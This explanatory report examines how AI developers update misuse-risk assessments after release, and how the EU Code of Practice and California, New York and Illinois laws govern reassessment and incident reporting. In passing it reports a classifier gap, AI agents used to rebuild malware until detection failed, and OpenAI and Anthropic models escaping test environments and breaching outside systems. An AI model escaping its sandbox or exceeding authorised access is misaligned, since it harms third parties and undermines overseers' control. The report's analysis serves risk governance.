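# Updating AI risk assessments with evidence of misuse after release

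## How evidence of misuse bears on a risk assessment

Before companies release an advanced AI model, they try to establish how people could deliberately use it to cause harm. Their risk assessment is a documented judgement of how likely and how severe the harms from the model are, and whether they are acceptable. After release, the companies learn what people actually do with the model. Misuse evidence consists of observations of people using a released model, or trying to use it, for harmful ends. Updating an assessment means using that evidence to reconsider the earlier judgement, so a case an investigator finds in March can change what the company wrote the previous autumn.

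### What a pre-release assessment contains

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, treats misuse risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its size. To estimate either, a developer needs a threat model, which describes who could use a model to cause a given harm, what steps they would take, how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches a simple threat model in which criminal groups with moderate resources attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. The groups use AI to collect e-mail addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Because each step then takes less skill and time, attacks become more frequent and succeed more often.

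A threat model becomes quantitative when the developer attaches parameters to it, meaning numbers such as attempts per year or the chance that an attempt succeeds. In its barest form the calculation is:

expected yearly harm = N × f × p × H

Here N is the number of attackers, f the number of attempts each makes in a year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the damage from a successful attempt. An attack usually has several steps, so p is the product of the chances of success at each step. Most current risk models treat those chances as independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider that assumption rarely justified in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, an account of a workshop with 22 experts, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

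Capability tests supply some of the numbers in a risk assessment. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers rely on three main methods for weapons and cyber risks. Automated tests give the model questions and multi-step tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials compare people who have the model with a control group who do not. The developer then compares the results with its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. It describes the safeguards it has in place and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, Ziosi and colleagues explain, the developer adds mitigations and assesses it again.

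Developers set out most of their risk assessment in two kinds of document, which they publish or submit. A Framework describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks in general. The EU Code of Practice calls it a Safety and Security Framework, and US state laws call it a frontier AI framework. A Model Report covers one model's risks and safeguards. Signatories of the EU Code give it to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission.

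Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk assessment called *Risk Report* in February 2026. One of its four threat models concerns individuals or small groups with limited resources who seek known chemical or biological weapons. Tests had shown that Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry. The company weighed this against its protections, which included classifiers (programs that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones) and a continuing search for jailbreaks, the prompts that get around safeguards. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". The other three threat models covered novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models themselves, and automated research. None of the four covered criminal hacking, although much of the misuse evidence that Anthropic publishes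 concerns it.

### The assumptions that only use can test

Jackson and colleagues list the assumptions in such models that can go out of date: how often attackers attempt a given scenario, how much expertise each step requires, how well defences work, and how much an AI model's abilities help attackers in practice. Tests before release mainly provide evidence about the last of these. The others depend heavily on what people outside the company choose to do.

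Testers cannot easily imitate real attackers. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a developer may lack an attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and that realistic imitation may be too dangerous or unethical. Test prompts are also unrepresentative. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) explains that testers often choose prompts because they are likely to make the model fail. This helps find weaknesses but is of little use for estimating how often they matter. The paper proposes simulating the new model's deployment with a representative sample of real conversations. This should improve forecasts of how the model will treat the kind of users the company already has, but it cannot reveal which new users the model's added capabilities will attract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a general evaluation gap, in which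 test performance does not reliably predict behaviour in the world and no test programme anticipates every failure.

Field evidence can show something about who attempts misuse. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account holder a risk score and found that technical skill correlated only weakly (r = 0.28) with the rest of the score. Anyone whose threat model assumes that only skilled attackers carry out serious attacks would need to justify that assumption given this finding. However, the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work.

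About 69% of the same 832 accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, and 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had markedly higher risk scores than average.

How often people attempt misuse is harder to estimate, because a developer can count only the cases it notices. Nobody knows precisely the detection probability, which is the chance that the developer notices and records a case that occurs. Whether attempts succeed is harder still to establish, because an investigator may watch someone build working malware and never learn whether they used it. For this reason, Guru and colleagues add the components of their score instead of multiplying them, so that a case with no known victim does not score zero.

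Whether safeguards hold also depends on how they are operated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a second Risk Report, which Anthropic published in August 2026. The company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The February assessment, which counted classifiers among its protections, appeared during that period. Testing how well a classifier recognises dangerous requests would not have exposed the gap, because the problem was where the classifier was running.

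### Where misuse evidence comes from

The most detailed evidence comes from account investigations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and openly available information as sources of leads. Investigators can then read what the user asked for and reconstruct the method. In one case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), an operator whom the company links to Russian state espionage used AI agents to check whether security products recognised the group's malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. Such a case gives assessors reason to revisit any threat model that relies on malware detection to slow attackers down.

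Published threat reports let outsiders, including rival developers, learn from such investigations, but the cases are deliberately selected. Anthropic states that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Cases chosen this way can show that a type of misuse is possible, but they are not a sound basis for calculating how often it occurs.

Outside incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, collect reports of harm from many systems. Participation is voluntary, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the databases lack interoperability. Entries often omit which tools the attacker used. Police and victims know most about the damage but may know nothing about the software behind it, while the developer usually has the conversation on file but can't see what happened to the victim. Joining the two records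 is therefore worth considerable effort, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers work with law enforcement, hosting platforms and outside researchers to track real incidents.

Post-market monitoring is the legal term for gathering information about a model's use and effects after it is on the market. A serious incident, also a legal term, is an event that causes one of the grave harms listed in the EU AI Act, and the provider must report it. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses count as evidence of misuse when someone was trying to do harm, and they matter because there is no data on completed catastrophes.

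### The procedure in six steps

Standards bodies and researchers describe the update in different vocabularies, but the work comes down to this sequence:

1. Observe. The developer collects cases from its own systems and from outside, including attempts that its safeguards stopped.
2. Record. Someone writes each case up in a form that another person can use later: who acted, what they sought, what the model contributed, what happened next, and how sure the investigator is of each point.
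3. Compare. An analyst sets the case beside the assumptions in the assessment. This works only if the assumptions are on paper, and Jackson and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each one with its supporting evidence and the confidence placed in it.
4. Revise. The analyst changes the parameters or the structure of the threat model. In statistical terms the prior, the probability distribution for a parameter before the new evidence, gives way to the posterior, the distribution after it.
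5. Decide. A person with authority asks whether the revised risk is still acceptable or has crossed a threshold, and whether to add safeguards, restrict access or leave things as they are.
6. Document. The developer writes down what changed and why, or why nothing did. The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks for a comparison between past predictions and the actual impact of comparable models already in use.

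Either a review cadence or a trigger can start the sequence. A review cadence is a fixed interval at which the developer reviews an assessment, whether or not anything has happened. A trigger is an event or finding that obliges the developer to review the assessment before the next scheduled date. Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that a calendar alone was not enough and that changes in the evidence should prompt updates. A calendar-only system reacts too slowly when attackers change their methods and wastes effort when they have not.

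Responding to misuse is a separate and faster process than updating a risk assessment. Anthropic describes its threat intelligence work as detecting, investigating, attributing, disrupting, strengthening and sharing, where strengthening means using findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards. This work is useful, but it doesn't require anyone to revisit the estimated likelihood of harm. A company could ban every account it finds and improve its filters each month while its assessment still contained last year's figure for attempts. Anthropic's public description is short and covers only one team, so other parts of the company may use the findings to update its estimates. The weakness is not unique to Anthropic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had promised to update its risk domains at least yearly but had not described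 how a new risk found after release would lead to further threat modelling.

Risk ratings can change in response to events. In its system card (the document of test results that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low. It cited greater uncertainty after disclosures of how its models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents concerned the models' own conduct, not misuse by customers, but an update based on misuse needs the same kind of reasoning, in which an event lowers confidence in an earlier judgement and the company publishes a revised one.

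### Wrong estimates and missing paths

A case of misuse can show that an estimate in the risk assessment was wrong or that the assessment was missing a path to harm. These errors call for different corrections.

In a hypothetical ransomware assessment, a developer assumes that 200 groups will use its model, that each will attack five firms a year, that 2% of attacks will succeed, and that each success will cost the victim $500,000. That gives 20 successful attacks and $10 million of expected damage a year. Investigations after release then suggest that each group makes about 15 attempts a year. If nothing else changes, the expected damage rises to $30 million. The assessment described the attack correctly but underestimated how often each group would attempt it, so the developer corrects that number and asks whether it would have accepted the higher expected damage.

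Suppose the same invented assessment assumes that every attacker breaks into the victim's own network. An investigator then finds a group that used the model to break into a payroll software company and, through it, reached 300 client firms at once. No value of the old parameters describes this attack, so the developer has to add a second path with its own parameters, such as how many suppliers attackers try in a year and how many clients each supplier exposes. In September 2026 Anthropic described a similar real case, in which criminals breached a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

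Correcting an estimate can raise or lower it, but adding a missing path can only raise the total, at least until the developer finds safeguards for that path. Jackson and colleagues report a related worry from their workshop that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk because they cover so few scenarios.

Missing paths are also harder to notice because new behaviour tends to be recorded under existing categories. Guru and colleagues sorted 13,873 observations into MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. Yet the highest-scoring attacker in the study used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers each used. That attacker stood out for using a system in which an AI agent chained the stages of an attack together with little human direction. The catalogue had no entry for this, so a count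 of techniques would have missed it. Investigators need space in the record to describe in plain words how the attack worked.

If the observed success rate is ten times the estimate, it can be hard to tell whether the estimate was simply poor or attackers found a method that nobody had modelled. It is worth ruling out an unmodelled method before adjusting the estimate.

### Sparse, partial and late evidence

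Updating a risk assessment with this evidence is difficult because models change and there are almost no cases of the gravest harms. The catastrophes that the threat models describe have not occurred, and Jackson and colleagues find the near misses poorly documented. Developers also see only part of the misuse that occurs. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the share of account holders rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise, so attributing all of it to attackers could overstate the change by an unknown amount.

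The evidence also arrives late, and it describes models that are no longer the newest. Anthropic (2026) issued its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on June 9, and the card for their successors is dated September 1. The company's threat report that September covered activity it had disrupted since the previous December. None of the misuse involved the Fable or Mythos models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic says the Fable and Mythos models have strong safeguards against cyber misuse, which may well be the reason. But attackers had also had less time with these models, and some cases may have gone undetected. The absence of cases is not yet enough to distinguish between these explanations.

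Developers have to use evidence about older models to assess newer ones. The U.S. AI Safety Institute calls a deployed model with similar capabilities a proxy model. It advises developers to use what they learn about the proxy's real-world effects when they assess the next model, and to state how much uncertainty the differences between the two introduce. Evidence about what attackers want probably carries over fairly well, but evidence about what they can achieve carries over less well because that is what the new model is most likely to change.

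## When the EU Code of Practice requires a new assessment

EU law partly determines when a developer must repeat a risk assessment. Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to every provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The provider is the company that puts the model on the market, usually its developer, and the models covered are the most advanced ones, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Act contains little about timing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, quotes the requirement to report incidents "without undue delay", and Article 55 sets no interval for repeating an assessment.

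The Code of Practice appeared on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's download page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The rules on reassessment are in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Following them is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a company had broken the Act even if it followed every measure.

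The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is relevant only to the few companies with models advanced enough to fall under Article 55, so it probably has no practical effect yet on many of the smaller signatories. Companies that have not signed are still bound by Article 55, but they may show compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A signatory can withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

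The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

### From a misuse finding to a new assessment

In the hypothetical payroll case from the previous section, criminals used a model to reach 300 firms through one software supplier, a path that the developer's threat model did not include.

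Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring from a model's release until its retirement. Developers must use it to determine whether a risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must take the chapter's eleven example methods into account but need not adopt any particular one. The most useful methods for finding misuse include searching known malware and public forums for patterns of use, logging inputs and outputs in ways that preserve privacy, and collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and resulting incidents. A developer that builds its own products on the model must monitor the model inside those products. The chapter has no equally firm rule for products that other companies build on the model, although the payroll criminals could just as easily have used one of those.

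The same measure requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as no riskier than one already assessed are exempt. Developers normally may not hold back the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Outside testing gives developers a chance to learn about a jailbreak before they see criminals using it.

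Measure 1.2 requires the developer to keep assessing a model throughout its life by running light tests at trigger points defined in its Framework, such as a date or an expansion of user access. The developer considers the results together with findings from monitoring and serious incidents. If this evidence warrants it, the developer must broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one. The developer must also carry out a full assessment before release and whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

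Whether the payroll case leads to a full assessment therefore depends mainly on the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is potentially the most useful provision in the chapter for anyone handling misuse evidence, because the developer must write down before release what would invalidate its justification. A developer might write that its justification depends on attackers reaching one firm at a time. The payroll case would plainly contradict that assumption. If the developer had written only that its justification would fail "if cyber risk increased substantially", it would be unclear whether the payroll case met that condition. The chapter requires risk tiers, its equivalent of thresholds, to be measurable, but does not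 require the same of these conditions.

Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training or access to new tools.
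3. People's use of the model, or the products that contain it, have changed materially or will do so.
4. Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with the model or a similar one.
5. Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as better test methods or evidence that the old tests do not reflect behaviour in the world.

Evidence of misuse can meet any of these grounds except the second, which concerns the model itself. The payroll case could fall under the third because criminals are using the model in a new way, under the fourth because firms have suffered harm, and under the fifth because the threat model did not include this path to harm. The fourth ground also covers events involving a "similar model" at another company. A similar model is one that the developer assumes, from public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities,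 tendencies and means of acting. OpenAI or Google could therefore have to review their own Model Reports after Anthropic publishes a threat report.

In the full assessment that follows, the developer returns to its list of risks. Measure 2.1 requires it to take into account information from monitoring and about serious incidents and near misses. The list must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The payroll case belongs under cyberattacks, so it should lead to a new scenario under Measure 2.2 rather than a new risk. That measure requires an appropriate number of scenarios for each risk.

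Measure 3.4 then requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The developer may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate". The format affects whether readers can see that misuse evidence has changed the estimate. In the earlier ransomware example, readers would see that the expected damage had tripled if the developer had reported a number, but a rating of "moderate" might well stay the same, and the chapter would permit that.

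Measure 4.1 requires the developer to decide whether the risk is acceptable by applying the criteria in its Framework. For the four compulsory risks, it must use risk tiers defined by what the model can do, and it may add risk estimates to the definitions. This limits the influence of misuse evidence, because learning that criminals make three times as many attempts does not show that the model has become more capable. The evidence can still affect the decision through the safety margin, which is the allowance for error that the developer must include. The margin must reflect uncertainties such as how accurate similar assessments have been and whether people will get around the safeguards, so a developer that has repeatedly underestimated attempts has a reason to widen it.

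If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add safeguards, assess the risk again and, as far as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model before proceeding. Some developers' Frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which apply when a company considers moving ahead because competitors may be releasing unsafe systems. At a July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code, the AI Office stressed that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

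### The deadlines

The chapter has separate deadlines for updating documents and for reporting incidents.

| What the developer must do | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Update the Model Report after learning of grounds for an update | "A reasonable amount of time" |
| Update it because of a deliberate change to the model | Before the change reaches the market |
| Update it for its most capable models | At least every six months, with three exemptions |
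| Assess the Framework | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds |
| Give the AI Office a confirmed update of either document | Five business days |
| First report on a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days |
| First report on a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days |
| First report on a death | Ten days |
| First report on serious harm to health, property or the environment, or on a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
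| Further reports on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

The six-month rule sets a regular schedule for updates, each of which requires a full assessment. The rule covers only a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk compared with one the developer has already assessed. Some models may therefore never reach a six-month review if their developer releases new ones often.

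Attackers can learn to do more with an unchanged model, but under the exemption for unchanged models, the passage of time alone would not require a new assessment. Only the grounds in Measure 7.6 would. The exemption may be narrower than this, because it also refers to "affordances", the means of acting mentioned above. The chapter does not define that word, and an appendix lists affordances together with other sources of risk, including the number of users and the motivation of malicious actors. If these also count as affordances, which the text leaves unclear, a surge of criminal interest would end the exemption.

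The five-business-day limit also allows more time than it appears to, because it starts only when the developer has "confirmed" the update, meaning that the update has received the approvals required by the company's own procedures. The limit therefore excludes the time spent deciding whether an update is needed, carrying out the assessment and obtaining approval. For a Model Report, the developer may take up to 15 business days if this helps it bring a model to market, provided that the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay.

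Measure 1.3 requires a developer to assess its Framework every 12 months from the model's release, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the developer is not following it. The assessment must list any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. A lapse such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers on contractors' chats would seem to belong in this assessment if the Framework relied on those classifiers. Near misses can also prompt an early assessment, but only if they are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable.

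Incident reports have much stricter deadlines. If the developer in the payroll example learned on 1 March that its model had been involved, and the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report would be due by 6 March. A reasonably likely suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to require a report. The report covers the dates, the harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer can add an analysis of root causes and any related patterns from monitoring later. Under Measure 9.1, it must also consult outside sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases, and tell users and other companies how to report incidents. Measure 9.4 requires it to keep the records for at least five years.

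A developer must keep reporting on an incident at least every four weeks until it is resolved. An incident counts as resolved only when the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. Banning the accounts involved is not enough on its own. Measure 9.2 also requires the developer to investigate the incident's causes and effects to inform its risk assessment.

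### What the text leaves to the developer

The developer judges whether it has reasonable grounds and whether the evidence materially undermines its justification. The chapter's glossary defines neither phrase. "Reasonable" is still a standard that others can check, so the AI Office could later conclude that any careful company would have seen the need for an update. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep track of their key decisions about risk and to be able to show them to the AI Office on request. These ought to include a decision that a misuse case did not warrant an update, although the chapter does not specifically mention such decisions. The required changelog, which explains how and why a document has changed, exists only when there has been an update.

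On a literal reading of Measure 7.6, a single near miss is grounds for an update and hence for a full assessment. Anthropic issued 832 bans for malicious cyber activity in one year, or more than two a day. If even a small share of those were near misses, the company would constantly be starting new assessments under that reading. In practice, a developer has to judge which cases matter, and the chapter provides no test for doing so.

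The Code also doesn't require a separate report for near misses. The AI Office may learn about them from an updated Model Report, or from a report on a serious incident that they appear connected to. If a safeguard fails ten times without causing serious harm, the failures might appear in neither. Developers must take this information into account, but regulators may not know it exists unless the AI Office asks for it.

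The chapter also prescribes no method for changing an estimate. Measure 3.4 calls for "state-of-the-art" methods, which the glossary defines as those at the forefront of research that go beyond accepted best practice. The measure does not require the developer to state a prior and a posterior, or to estimate its probability of detecting misuse. Two companies could therefore reach quite different estimates from the same evidence about the payroll attack, and both could claim to have followed the Code.

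Official guidance has so far added little. At the Taskforce meeting in July 2026, the AI Office presented ways that analysis of use after release can support monitoring and risk assessment. CADE's brief account does not include a procedure for turning that analysis into a revised estimate. The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents with models that pose systemic risk, but it does not establish when to update a Model Report. Its draft guidance on serious incidents covers Article 73 of the Act, which deals with high-risk AI systems. Further guidance is possible, and the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years.

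There are good reasons for some of this flexibility. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the chapter, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The measures should also be interpreted according to their purpose, because AI develops too quickly for fixed wording to keep up. This rule can also count against a developer, since a company that relied on a narrow reading to ignore a serious misuse case would be violating it.

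A fixed numerical trigger would reward poor monitoring. If the Code required a new assessment after every 50 confirmed misuse cases, a company with good investigators would reach 50 quickly, while one that hardly looked might never do so. Prescribing a statistical method would also be premature, because there are no completed catastrophes to test it on and researchers still disagree about basic assumptions.

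These arguments support letting a company choose how it revises an estimate more strongly than they support giving it an unlimited "reasonable" period to do so. The chapter sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents, even though the facts are usually least clear then. It could also set a deadline for an initial decision on whether a Model Report needs an update, and still allow more time for the full assessment.

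### Enforcement up to December 2026

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, access models, run its own evaluations and require safeguards. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual sales. A regulation that came into force on 10 August sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

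The AI Office has sources of information beyond what developers choose to report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on providers' models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of 60 independent experts can also request information and formally alert the AI Office to systemic risks. But the AI Office's staff is small for the number of documents and models it has to examine. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people when enforcement began.

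*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the first formal requests for information covered security, independent external testing and post-market monitoring. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, described the last of these as "monitoring how models are used". Measure 3.5 has therefore been part of enforcement from the start, but no published finding yet shows what the AI Office considers adequate.

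Most public attention has gone to incidents that did not involve misuse by customers. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

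In an earlier incident, in May, OpenAI's systems got into RubyGems, a site where programmers download software packages. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. A Commission spokesperson later confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident but that OpenAI had filed no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the rules, but noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

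The Code leaves some doubt about whether companies must report every serious cybersecurity breach. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) sets out, does not mention them. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that a breach with none of those consequences is not reportable. The hypothetical payroll attack would probably qualify because stealing the pay records of 300 firms could cause serious financial harm and might infringe data protection rights, but an attack that investigators stopped halfway might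 not qualify. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe more generally in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after such events.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests after judging that the documents they had given it voluntarily were insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as confirming only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

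Whether the Act covers these incidents is in dispute. The Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, but some lawyers point to the Act's exemption for research activities. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built on concepts such as "placing on the market". That makes it unclear how the AI Office's powers apply to a model that is still being tested. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could nevertheless count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

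The wording of the Code favours the Commission. Its recitals extend risk management to development before release, and Commitment 9 requires incident reporting throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act and cannot add to the duties the Act imposes. If the research exemption covers the tests, the companies' signatures alone would probably not give the Commission grounds for a fine.

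The dispute matters less for misuse by customers, because they are using a model that is already available. In those cases, it is harder to determine whether a developer reconsidered its assessment when it should have. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents. To do that in a misuse case, the AI Office would need to compare when investigators understood the case with the date and contents of the next Model Report. If no new report followed, it would also need the company's reasons.

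## When California, New York and Illinois require a review

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on severe risks from advanced AI models. The laws require developers to publish their safety procedures, follow them and report the most serious incidents. None of them expressly requires a new assessment because of what customers have done with a model, whereas under the EU Code a serious incident or near miss can oblige a developer to reassess a released model. In the three states, whether a developer reassesses a model depends mainly on what it has promised in its own Framework.

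California acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays some of its main duties until 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, finds that the three laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. The laws also share much of their wording, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common template.

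All three laws cover "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### California's SB 53

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a Framework on ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its response to incidents. It must also describe how it revisits and updates the Framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates". But the word "any" seems to allow a developer to have no such criteria, and the criteria concern the Framework rather than the assessment of a particular model.

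However, a criterion becomes binding once a developer writes it into its Framework. Suppose a Framework commits the company to reviewing its cyber thresholds within 60 days if investigators find criminals using a method that no threat model covers. If that happens and the company does nothing, California's Attorney General could sue, because SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to comply with a developer's own Framework. A company that promises only to update "as appropriate" runs much less risk of a lawsuit, so the law gives developers some reason to be vague.

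The developer must review its Framework at least once a year, regardless of what it commits to in the Framework. The law does not specify what evidence the review must cover, so a developer could complete it without looking at any records of misuse. If the developer makes a material change to the Framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The 30 days start when the developer makes the change, so it could take ten months to act on a finding and still meet the deadline.

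Assessments of individual models appear in a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card can serve as the report. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The developer has no duty to revise the report while the model stays the same, so evidence of misuse may not affect a published assessment until the next model comes out.

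SB 53 puts some indirect pressure on developers to update their assessments, because it bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A company that kept repeating an assessment it knew to be wrong could break this rule, though the law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Internal use would include AI agents that write the company's own code. It does not include what customers do, so the summaries need not mention the misuse that investigators find.

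The law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the Office includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. The law also doesn't require it to investigate the causes or reconsider its risk assessment, though the EU Code can require both after a serious incident.

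The Office must review the reports, which are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 it will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of them each year, so other developers may learn that certain kinds of incident have occurred without getting enough detail to test their own threat models.

### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version is closer to California's law and, among other changes, defines large developers by their revenue instead of the computing power they use, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

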